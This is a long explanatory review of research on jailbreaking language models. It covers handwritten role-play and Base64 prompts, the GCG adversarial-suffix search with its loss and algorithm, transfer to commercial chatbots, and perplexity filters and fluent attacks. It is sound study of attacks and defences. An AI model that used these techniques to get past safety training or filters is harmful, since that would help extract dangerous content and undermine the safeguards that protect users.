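| Forbid the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
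| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening, forbidden wording and Base64 | 56% | 66% |
| The same three, plus limits on style, website content and formatting | 94% | 81% |

The paired rows are the best evidence for competing objectives. On GPT-4, "Hello!" worked less well than an agreeable opening, and the reversed rules worked less well than the originals. Each pair should have scored about the same if any extra instruction could distract the model. The numbers are small, though, since 22% is seven requests and 6% is two.

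The combined attacks did far better than their individual parts. The one with the most parts also succeeded on 93% of the larger set of 317 requests for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude. Wei and colleagues had not looked at this set while designing the attacks, so they could not have fitted the attacks to it.

They also counted how many of the 32 requests each model answered under at least one of 28 attacks. The result was 100% for all three models, but it can't be compared with the rates in the table because the attacker gets 28 tries per request.

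Training a model against one type of attack can block that type but leave the model vulnerable to others. AIM never succeeded against Claude, which refused every harmful request that came with a role-play prompt, and even a harmless one. Claude had apparently learned to refuse that kind of prompt, but the combined attacks still worked on it.

### How well the explanation holds up

Wei and colleagues predicted that making models larger would not solve either problem. They traced competing objectives to the goal of training itself. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 was based, training roughly maximized

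reward − β × drift + γ × fit to ordinary text,

where the reward is high for answers people prefer, drift is the distance from the model that training started with, and β and γ set how much the other terms count. A larger model trained this way still has to trade safety against the other terms. But the formula doesn't determine which side wins on a given prompt. Claude refused all 32 requests despite the agreeable opening, so the attacker does not always benefit from the conflict.

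Wei and colleagues expected mismatched generalization to get worse with scale, because a larger model understands more kinds of input. The Base64 results fit this prediction. GPT-4 answered 34% of the encoded requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an on-topic answer to 3% and an unclear response to 91%, apparently because it could not read them. The role-play prompt AIM showed the opposite pattern, succeeding on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% to GPT-4. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-4 had also gone through extensive safety training. It does show that a new ability can open a new route for attackers, such as harmful requests in Base64 that a less capable filter can't read and so can't block. For this reason, Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

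It is less clear from the explanation which cause makes a particular attack work. DAN may succeed because its instructions compete with refusal, or because safety training included too few stories about rule-free AIs. Even Base64 mixes the two causes. Encoding only the request worked much less well than encoding the answer too. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that a readable start to the reply helps the model refuse. The agreeable opening also exploits the influence of a reply's first words.

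The mismatched generalization explanation also risks being true by definition. If a model understands a harmful request and answers it, safety training has failed to generalize to that request. Predicting the failure would require knowing what the training covered, which OpenAI and Anthropic kept private. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their ideas only indirectly.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) tries to define the causes more precisely, as regions of the training data. Competing objectives covers the region where responses are both helpful and harmful, so the goals of training conflict. Mismatched generalization covers text that the model saw in pretraining but that safety training left out. The paper adds lack of robustness, which covers harmful content that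 safety training included with too few examples, so small changes to a prompt can get past the safety training.

Anyone with access to the training data could test these definitions. They also cover attacks that slightly alter a prompt the model would normally refuse, such as the typos that revived old jailbreaks. But the difference between content with too few examples and content with none is a matter of degree. Peláez-González and colleagues also needed a separate category for attacks that exploit several weaknesses at once.

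Shida, Imai and Kansa tested whether techniques that a model resists separately can succeed together in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026). They attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with an educational framing, an expert role and an extra task in which the model rated its own answer. The framing alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and all three together succeeded in five. They concluded that safety training had covered the individual techniques but not their combinations.

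The result agrees with the combined attacks of 2023 but is weak evidence for that conclusion. The framing was the only technique Shida and colleagues tried alone, so the other two might have worked without it. The framing and the self-rating task also succeeded in five categories without the expert role. The researchers suggested that the extra tasks leave the model with too little capacity to check for safety, but they did not compare them with equally demanding tasks of another kind. Competing objectives could also explain the result, since each technique adds an instruction that the model can't follow if it refuses.

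### What people without expertise come up with

Walker and the most active Discord users were enthusiasts. To find out whether ordinary users could also jailbreak a model, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people to make GPT-3.5 write a believable fake news story. All had used ChatGPT before. The study called the half who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10 novices, and the other half experts. Participants learned what a jailbreak was but saw no examples. They could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

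Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, as did 11 of the experts, and all of these requests failed. Next, 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too. Experts mostly borrowed from known jailbreaks, including names like DAN. Novices who kept going often invented their own pretexts and role-play, and their prompts were more varied than the experts'. Some presented the story as a way to protect someone from harm, a pretext that Yu and colleagues had not seen in the 448 jailbreaks they had collected online. Everyone who used this pretext got at least one detailed answer.

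Experts did better than novices overall, and some novices got only refusals. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.116), although with 46 people in each group the study could have missed a modest benefit. Asking ChatGPT for a complete jailbreak failed, but asking for parts of one, such as a plausible excuse, often worked.

The study shows that people with little knowledge of jailbreaking could get past GPT-3.5's refusals, but their task was probably one of the easier ones. When Yu and colleagues tested their collected jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, requests for misinformation succeeded more often than any other kind. The participants were also young (59 were aged 18 to 25) and had rated their own expertise.

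Yu and colleagues also tested which parts of AIM, the role-play prompt from the table, made it work. Changing the AI character's name made little difference. Removing either the statements that the character had no ethics or the statements that it never refused cut the success rate by almost half. This gives some support to the competing objectives explanation, since the instructions mattered more than the details of the story.

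The length of a jailbreak prompt mattered less to its success than users seemed to think. Yu and colleagues found a weak rank correlation between the two (0.26), and Shen and colleagues found a weaker correlation (0.16) that was not statistically significant, perhaps because they tested fewer prompts.

### Cheap and readable, but easy to patch

HotFlip and the trigger searches of 2019 needed gradients from a model's weights, which OpenAI did not release for ChatGPT. Writing jailbreaks by hand required only access to the chat window. Because the prompts were in plain English, anyone could understand an earlier version and change it.

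Many handwritten jailbreaks were universal, meaning that users could put the same text in front of any question, and some transferred to models they weren't written for. Nearly 90% of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website, were for GPT-3.5, but in tests by Shen and colleagues, the best prompts succeeded 91.0% of the time on PaLM 2 and 95.0% on Vicuna.

However, people had no systematic way to search for better prompts. They could tell little from a refusal about how close a prompt had come to working, whereas a gradient search can rank thousands of candidates by their estimated effect. Participants in the 92-person study seem to have given up on many prompts too early. Yu and colleagues took 766 of the participants' failed prompts and had one language model rewrite them while another scored the responses. Within 100 rounds, rewritten versions of 729 of these prompts produced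 fake news.

Readable prompts were also easy for developers to find and train against, especially when users posted them publicly. The general types of jailbreak lasted longer than specific wordings. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Anyone Can Jailbreak* that posing as an expert no longer worked on the newest models, but fictional role-play sometimes still did, despite significant fixes. Some handwritten prompts had asked the model to begin its reply agreeably, and later in 2023 researchers automated the search for text that would produce such an opening.

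## 2023: automated search for adversarial suffixes

By the spring of 2023, users were getting past ChatGPT's refusals with role-play prompts, but automated searches still did badly against chat models. In the toxic-word test by Carlini and colleagues, the search program ARCA succeeded against Vicuna at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%, even when the programs could change 30 tokens. Carlini and colleagues published these results in June 2023 and attributed them to programs too weak to find the inputs that would have worked, rather than to safety training that had made Vicuna robust. A better search showed a month later that they were right.

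### A robust model or a weak attack?

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, a program meant to find a model's failures before its developer releases it. ARCA searches for a prompt and an output together. The output must be the model's most likely continuation of the prompt, and the pair must have a property the auditor chose. In a search for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the name of a US senator, ARCA found "Oklahoma Senator", which GPT-2 continued with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas.

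ARCA works much like AutoPrompt, but it averages the gradients at several random tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current token. Jones and colleagues suspected that this helped because a linear estimate gets worse as the new token gets further from the one used to compute the gradient. ARCA also computes exactly how likely each candidate output token is to follow the text before it, which the gradient doesn't capture. This exact calculation only matters when the output can change during the search.

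The averaging seems to have helped. Jones and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 produce specific three-token toxic comments. ARCA succeeded on 58% of the comments that at least one run of any program had elicited, AutoPrompt on 29% and GBDA on 4%. The researchers also gave 100 of the prompts they had found on GPT-2 to the much larger GPT-3, which produced something toxic for 20 of them.

The toxic-word test was harder than the one Jones and colleagues had run, because they had let ARCA choose the tokens right before the output, which a chatbot's user can't do. Carlini and colleagues also placed the attack in harmless conversations from a public dataset. Even ARCA's 8% may be slightly too high, because they counted any reply that contained the chosen word. In one of these replies, Vicuna swore at the user, said it was kidding and offered to help.

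To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew had a solution. For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", whatever text comes before, but it may close the bracket instead if the earlier text is "The first name [". The researchers took many passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each one and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. They then chose a continuation that only about one sequence in a million produced, and tested whether ARCA and GBDA could find a sequence that would produce it.

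Brute force had already shown that each puzzle had a solution, so any failure was due to the search program. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. Carlini and colleagues then made the task easier by allowing more tokens than the known solution needed. With ten times as many, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

The puzzles showed that the programs could miss solutions on GPT-2, which should have been easier to attack than a safety-trained model, but not that any text would make Vicuna misbehave. For evidence of that, Carlini and colleagues turned to chat models that accept images. These models convert a picture into embeddings and feed them to a language model along with the user's text, so an attacker can use ordinary gradient descent on the pixels. The researchers started from random noise and took up to 500 steps to make the reply begin with a chosen toxic phrase. The attack succeeded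 every time on all four systems they tested, some of which used Vicuna as their language model.

So some embeddings made these language models write abuse, although possibly no sequence of real tokens matched them. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that "an improved NLP optimization attack" might do the same to a safety-trained model with text alone. Their reasons were that the image attacks worked and that the existing text attacks missed solutions known to exist.

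### What GCG optimizes

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published by Zou, Wang and colleagues in July 2023, confirmed the conjecture with an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Two of the earlier researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also worked on it. GCG adds a 20-token suffix to a harmful request and changes the suffix one token at a time until the model is likely to start its reply by agreeing.

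For a request r, a suffix s and a target opening made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, GCG minimizes the loss

L(s) = −log p(t₁ | r, s) − log p(t₂ | r, s, t₁) − … − log p(tₙ | r, s, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Each term measures how unlikely one token of the opening is under the model, given the request, the suffix and the earlier tokens of the opening. The loss is zero if the model gives the whole opening a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

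For example, an attacker might ask for a joke about cats from a model trained to refuse such jokes. The target opening would be "Sure, here's a joke about cats", but this example uses only "Sure, here's" to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose this target has three tokens, "Sure", the comma and "here's", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. The loss with natural logarithms is then about 4.6 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 5.4. Most of it comes from "Sure", because a model that has written "Sure," is already likely to continue with "here's". A suffix that raised the probability of "Sure" to 0.6 would cut the loss to about 1.3.

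People had already used this idea in handwritten prompts that asked models to begin with a cheerful agreement. GCG searches for any tokens that make the agreement likely, so the model doesn't have to follow such an instruction. The attacker also doesn't have to know what the harmful answer should say. Carlini and colleagues had found that a model whose reply began with harmful text tended to continue in the same way, and Zou and colleagues relied on a similar tendency after an agreement. The target repeats the subject of the request, which presumably makes the model less likely to write "Sure" and then change the subject.

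This goal also takes little compute to measure. The program places the target after the prompt and runs the model once to get the probability of every target token, so it doesn't have to generate a reply and judge it.

### How the search works

The suffix starts as a row of exclamation marks. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, the program then repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Run the model forward and backward on the request, the suffix and the target. This gives a first-order estimate for every possible token swap at every position in the suffix.
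2. For each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, so each step tests about a tenth of them. Kolter (2023), a co-author of the work, said in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that the gradients were good enough to suggest candidates, but that the researchers couldn't trust them to pick the best one.

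In this made-up example, the suffix has two tokens and a current loss of 5.4, and the program has shortlisted and tested these four swaps.

| Swap | Loss predicted by the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 becomes "teapot" | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Position 1 becomes "kindly" | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Position 2 becomes "joke" | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Position 2 becomes "violet" | 5.1 | 5.3 |

GCG chooses "joke" because it has the lowest exact loss, even though it ranked third in the gradient's predictions. Choosing by the gradient alone would select "teapot" and raise the loss.

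GCG makes one change to AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt chooses a position in advance and tests candidates only there. In the same example, if it had chosen position 1, its best swap would have been "kindly", with a loss of 5.0. GCG tests swaps at many positions before deciding which token to change, so it doesn't waste a step on a position where no swap helps much. It can do this with the same number of test runs per step.

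Kolter called the method "about the simplest thing you could possibly do" with gradients, and said that none of the more elaborate searches his team had tried worked much better. The team avoided optimizing the embeddings directly because the result almost never matches real tokens.

### One suffix for many requests

So far, the suffix belongs to a single request. To make it universal, Zou and colleagues used one suffix for 25 harmful requests, each with its own target opening, and minimized the sum of the losses. To help it transfer, they also added up the losses on several models:

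total loss(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘⱼ(s),

where m runs over the models and j over the requests. The sum over requests does the same job as the averaging in the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues.

Zou and colleagues improved this in two ways. They rescaled the gradients to the same length before adding them, which presumably stops one request from dominating the shortlist. They also began with a single request and added the next one only when the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all 25.

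The models used in a single search had to divide text into tokens in the same way, because the program adds up their gradients token by token. Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of chat models, met this requirement because both were built on Meta's LLaMA. The resulting suffix is plain text, so an attacker can also paste it into a model that divides text differently.

Some of the suffixes were partly readable. Zou and colleagues noticed that one contained a fairly clear instruction to repeat the first sentence with the word "Sure". The search had started from exclamation marks and followed noisy gradients, yet it produced something close to the handwritten request for an agreeable opening. Anecdotally, the researchers found that suffixes built on several requests and models seemed more likely to contain readable parts, but many suffixes had little visible structure.

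### AdvBench

To test GCG, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a benchmark of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests, which they call behaviours. The strings, such as threats and insults, average 16 tokens, and an attack on one succeeds only if the model outputs it exactly. An attack on a request succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out, which a person may have to judge by reading the response. Wrong or useless instructions could therefore count as a success.

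A language model wrote most of AdvBench. The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 requests themselves, then repeatedly showed five of them to a version of Vicuna without safety training and asked it for ten more. This method builds a large test set quickly but can produce many similar items. Of the 15 sample requests printed in the paper, five concern hacking or malicious software, and two ask for instructions for identity theft in slightly different words. When near-duplicates end up on both sides of the split, a suffix can succeed on test requests that closely resemble the ones used to find it.

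### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, which adjusts embeddings and repeatedly rounds them to real tokens. Each method optimized 20 tokens for 500 steps. The table gives success rates for the two strongest methods on Vicuna-7B and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with more thorough safety training.

| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG |
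|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| A separate suffix for each request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix, on the 25 requests used in the search | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| One suffix, on 100 other requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

GBDA and PEZ never produced an exact string, and they succeeded on at most 11% of requests in the other tests.

Producing exact strings is the hardest test of control, because the program has to make every token of the output likely. GCG did far better than AutoPrompt on both models. But these results are weaker evidence about jailbreaking, because the 20 tokens made up the whole user message and there was no request for the model to refuse. A search might also reach a string partly by putting some of its words in the prompt. Jones and colleagues had prevented this in their own test by not letting the prompt and output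 share any tokens.

The last row is the best evidence that one suffix can switch off refusals in general. On Llama 2, a suffix built on 25 requests worked on 84 of 100 others. Oddly, suffixes built for individual requests worked only 56% of the time, even though each had to work on just one request. One possible reason is that a suffix built for one request can make its target opening likely without making the model go on to comply, while a suffix built for many requests can't rely on the quirks of a single one. The difference could also be luck, since the universal figure comes from one suffix per model.

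GCG has remained a standard method for attacking models whose weights are public. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) used it successfully on gpt-oss-20b, a model almost three times the size of the Llama 2 model in the table, although the attack was less effective than on smaller models. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) still uses the fixed-length suffix as its baseline and studies the effect of placing the tokens elsewhere in the prompt.

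### Why nobody had done it earlier

GCG is a small change to a method from 2020, so Zou and colleagues asked why earlier attacks on language models had done so much worse. They answered that earlier researchers had mostly been trying to fool text classifiers, where fooling them with junk text proved little, and they suspected that this way of thinking had carried over to language models. They also pointed out that extracting harmful answers only became a reasonable goal once models were capable enough to give them.

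This can't be the whole explanation, because Wallace and colleagues had already used nonsense triggers on GPT-2 in 2019. But GPT-2 could provide little information that an attacker would want, which fits the point about capability.

The results for AutoPrompt suggest another reason. With the new goal of an affirmative opening, this older search reached 98% on Vicuna, the same as GCG. ARCA had reached only 8% in the toxic-word test, although Jones and colleagues had found it to be a better search than AutoPrompt. Much of the improvement on Vicuna therefore seems to come from the new goal. Making a model follow a harmless conversation with a particular insult probably takes far more control than making it answer a harmful request with "Sure, here's", which is a more natural continuation. On Llama 2, the search method also mattered, and GCG raised the success rate from AutoPrompt's 35% to 84%.

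However, the two papers may have attacked different models. The toxic-word study calls its model "Vicuna", but its link to the weights leads to StableVicuna, a version that another group had trained further with human feedback. That extra training could explain some of the gap.

### From open models to commercial chatbots

The researchers had not planned to attack commercial chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they were discussing their successful attack on Meta's open model when Zifan Wang decided to try it on ChatGPT, and they were surprised that it worked.

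The full test used three suffixes. Two came from separate searches on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and the third came from a search that added two Guanaco models of the same sizes. The test also used one long suffix made by joining the three. It applied these suffixes to 388 requests from AdvBench, without adapting them further to the commercial models. Claude 1 in the table is the Instant version.

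| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request and an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
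| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row, which the paper calls an ensemble, contains the most widely quoted figures. It counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked, so it measures an attacker's success rate over four tries. The best single suffix for GPT-4 succeeded 34.5% of the time. The attacker got even more tries against PaLM-2. The researchers set the other commercial models to give the same answer every time, but they let PaLM-2's answers vary and counted a success if any of eight responses complied. With four suffixes, that allowed up to 32 responses to each request.

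Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text gives success rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, but the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. For GPT-4, that is a difference of about 26 of the 388 requests. The text also says elsewhere that the attack succeeded on more than half of the requests to GPT-4, which the table contradicts. For exact strings on Llama 2, the text gives 55% in one place and 57% in another. The researchers revised the paper in December 2023 and may have updated some figures but not others. These discrepancies don't change the overall result.

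Even the lower figures were a large improvement on asking the model in plain words to begin its reply agreeably, which worked on 13.1% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude or PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues often got success rates close to 100% on open models they had not used in the search. The plain instruction worked about as well as the suffixes on one of these models, Pythia-12B, so that result is weak evidence that GCG works.

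Longer suffixes and longer searches did not always raise the success rate. Joining the suffixes raised it on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long prompt and replied with a request for clarification. In the run on Vicuna and Guanaco, the success rate on commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then started to fall, while the loss on the open models stayed low, apparently because the suffix had begun to exploit details of the models used in the search. Zou and colleagues nevertheless took the suffix with the lowest loss from each 500-step run, so an earlier one might have transferred better.

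One of the researchers reworded by hand the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each, for instance by asking for a "tutorial" instead of "instructions". With the suffixes added, nearly all of the reworded requests succeeded. The researchers also got at least one harmful answer from Claude 2 by first playing a word game with it in which harmless words stood for the key terms of the request. They suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface was blocking some prompts before they reached the model, and the substituted words seemed to get past it.

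### Why the suffixes transferred

A suffix built on Vicuna could also work on GPT-3.5, whose weights the search never used. Zou and colleagues suggested that this was partly because of how Vicuna was trained. According to LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), the developers fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Vicuna therefore learned to imitate ChatGPT, probably including how it refuses requests. Researchers who attack image classifiers had long known that attacks transfer better between a model and its imitation than between unrelated models.

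This would also affect how to interpret the differences between the commercial models. GPT-4 resisted more often than GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 resisted almost every time. Zou and colleagues warned that the comparison could be misleading because the search had used imitations of GPT-3.5 but not of the others, so the results might not show that newer models were getting safer. They proposed building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks on the originals then succeeded more often.

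In their paper, suffixes built on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers transferred better, on average, than suffixes from the other models they tried. But this average covers a group of commercial models, so it doesn't show whether Claude in particular became easier to attack.

Imitation is a weaker explanation for PaLM-2, since Google trained it independently and the suffixes still worked on it, though with the extra tries. In his talk, Kolter said that the reasons for transfer were "all hypothesis right now". He didn't believe that similar architectures were responsible, and he thought that Vicuna's training data explained only part of the result. He thought the most likely cause was that companies train their models on much of the same text. Models might then learn the same patterns, including some that help them predict text but mean nothing to people. A suffix that exploits one of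 these patterns could work on every model that has learned it.

None of the experiments in the paper tests this idea directly, and later studies raised doubts about how reliably suffixes transfer at all.

### How the companies responded

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about the attack a few days before publishing it. They printed some suffixes and held back others. On their website, they argued that the techniques were simple and that any determined team would have discovered them. They expected the companies to block the printed suffixes but doubted that anyone could fully fix the underlying weakness, since researchers had worked on the same problem in image classifiers for about ten years without solving it.

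Cade Metz (2023) reported reactions to the work in *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots*, an article for The New York Times. All three companies said they were working on their defences. Somesh Jha, a security researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Google, called the work "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink how it built guardrails. Kolter told the newspaper that an attacker could quickly produce as many new suffixes as they liked. An attacker with GCG could respond to a patch by running the program again instead of writing a new prompt by hand.

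Even the known suffixes seem to have remained unblocked for months. In December 2023, more than four months after the disclosure, Kolter used a suffix printed in the paper in a live demonstration on GPT-3.5. He warned the audience that it worked about half the time, and it succeeded on the first try.

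## 2023 to 2026: filters, transfer and explanations of suffix attacks

Most GCG suffixes look like noise. Within about a month of the paper by Zou and colleagues, researchers proposed filters that use this trait to catch both new and known suffixes.

### Filters for text that looks like noise

These filters measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of t tokens, x₁ to xₜ,

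perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A message's perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives its tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If every token has a probability of 1/1000, the perplexity is 1,000. The simplest filter rejects any message whose perplexity is above a threshold.

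Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GCG to make 1,407 prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Almost 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200, excluding those whose suffix was still the initial row of exclamation marks. But some ordinary prompts had a perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. Code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English raised perplexity, especially in short messages.

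A GCG suffix makes a prompt longer, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set. On a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, it scored 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000. It caught none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks, which had perplexities similar to normal text.

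Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that flags prompts above a perplexity threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, so these harmful requests would pass without a suffix. On five open models, the filter let through at most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes. It also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary prompts, ranging from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the model.

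An attacker might hide a suffix from this filter by adding ordinary text. For example, if 20 tokens of noise with a perplexity of 8,000 follow 40 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, the whole message has a perplexity of about 147. Jain and colleagues therefore tested a second filter that checks ten tokens at a time. It caught every GCG suffix but flagged 8.9% of ordinary prompts. They considered rejecting about one in ten legitimate messages untenable, and suggested using the filter to decide which messages need another check.

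They also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and adds perplexity to the loss that GCG minimizes. GCG could not satisfy both goals well, and as the weight on perplexity rose, the success rate soon fell below that of harmful requests with no suffix. At a moderate weight, almost all the attacks passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the ten-token one. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share of attacks that passed the ten-token filter from 17% to 32%.

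An attacker who can adjust pixels would probably have met both goals easily. Jain and colleagues thought the result suggested that filters might work better for text than they had for images, but said a stronger search program could change this.

### Searching for fluent text

In October 2023, two groups published such programs, and both called theirs AutoDAN, after the handwritten DAN prompts.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a handwritten jailbreak and uses a language model to reword it into a varied set of prompts. It scores each prompt by how likely the attacked model is to begin its reply agreeably, which GCG also optimizes for. It keeps the best prompts, swaps sentences between others and replaces words with near-synonyms that appeared in high-scoring prompts. The results stay fairly readable because the method recombines readable text. Alzantot and colleagues had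 used a similar evolutionary search to fool film-review classifiers.

The table compares this AutoDAN with GCG and the original handwritten prompt. Any response without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success.

| | Handwritten prompt | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the prompts for Llama 2 | 23 | 1,028 | 54 |
| Success on Vicuna, no filter | 34.2% | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| Success on Vicuna, with filter | 34.2% | 39.2% | 97.7% |
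| Success on Llama 2, no filter | 2.3% | 45.4% | 60.8% |
| Success on Llama 2, with filter | 2.3% | 0.0% | 60.8% |

Liu and colleagues' filter had no effect on AutoDAN. It also let through more GCG attacks on Vicuna than Jain and colleagues' filters did, although both groups based their thresholds on AdvBench requests. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 instead of the target model.

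Both the search and the handwritten starting point contributed to the results. Liu and colleagues built prompts on Llama 2 and tried them on GPT-3.5, where the original handwritten jailbreak worked 0.4% of the time. A basic version of the search succeeded 30.2% of the time when it started from a plain instruction and 45.4% when it started from the handwritten jailbreak. Adding rewording by a language model and the exchange of individual words raised the success rate to 65.8%.

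The other program, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also named *AutoDAN*, uses gradients and needs no handwritten jailbreak. It writes a suffix from left to right, choosing each token by its effect on the target opening and its probability after the preceding text. The balance between these criteria depends on how many tokens would read well at that point. Almost no token except "time" reads well after "once upon a", so readability largely determines the choice, whereas many tokens read well after "by" and the program can pick the one that helps the attack most.

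Zhu and colleagues report that the suffixes had lower perplexity than typical user prompts and often used the same strategies as handwritten jailbreaks, although the program had no examples of these. This suggests that people had found some of the same weaknesses as a search restricted to readable text.

Later results also show that perplexity filters work poorly against readable attacks. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), a filter cut the success rate of a GCG-based attack from 64.7% to 1.0%, but a set of more natural suffixes only fell from 76.9% to 76.0%. The median perplexity was 29,885 for the GCG suffixes and 23 for the natural ones. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found that a filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced gibberish and poorly against a readable one. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model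 for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) calls low perplexity "a de facto constraint" on attacks.

Defenders can also track how uncertain the model is about each next token, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) do in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. A fluent suffix may keep this uncertainty raised over many tokens, whereas one strange word raises it only briefly, so their detector adds up the increases and ignores isolated jumps. Defenders can check the model's answer too, since a successful attack has to produce harmful content however natural the prompt looks. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, applying a safety classifier to the responses cut the success rate of the natural suffixes from 76.9% to 17.5%.

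### The dispute over transfer

Zou and colleagues had reported that suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on several commercial chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how widely such suffixes transfer. They repeated the searches on the same families of models, with three runs for each combination of models, and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They used Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, to measure how much the suffixes raised the share of harmful responses. The average increase was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and on one version of Starling.

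The type of safety training seemed to matter. Suffixes from other models rarely worked on the six models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, that had been trained on people's or models' preferences between answers. The suffixes transferred more often to models such as Guanaco that had been trained only to imitate example answers, though one of these, OpenChat, was also resistant. Meade and colleagues concluded that training by imitation can teach a model to refuse plain requests without making it much more robust to attacks.

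Building suffixes on the six preference-trained models did not solve the problem. Suffixes built on the smaller Llama 2 model failed on the larger one, and vice versa. Some barely worked even on the model they were built for, and those built on the larger Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful responses by an average of only 4 percentage points. Zou and colleagues had found a single suffix that worked on 84% of new requests to the smaller Llama 2. The two studies used different judges and requests, but luck may explain much of the gap. When Meade and colleagues ran the search on both Llama 2 models together, two of the three suffixes produced no harmful responses.

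Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They claimed that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

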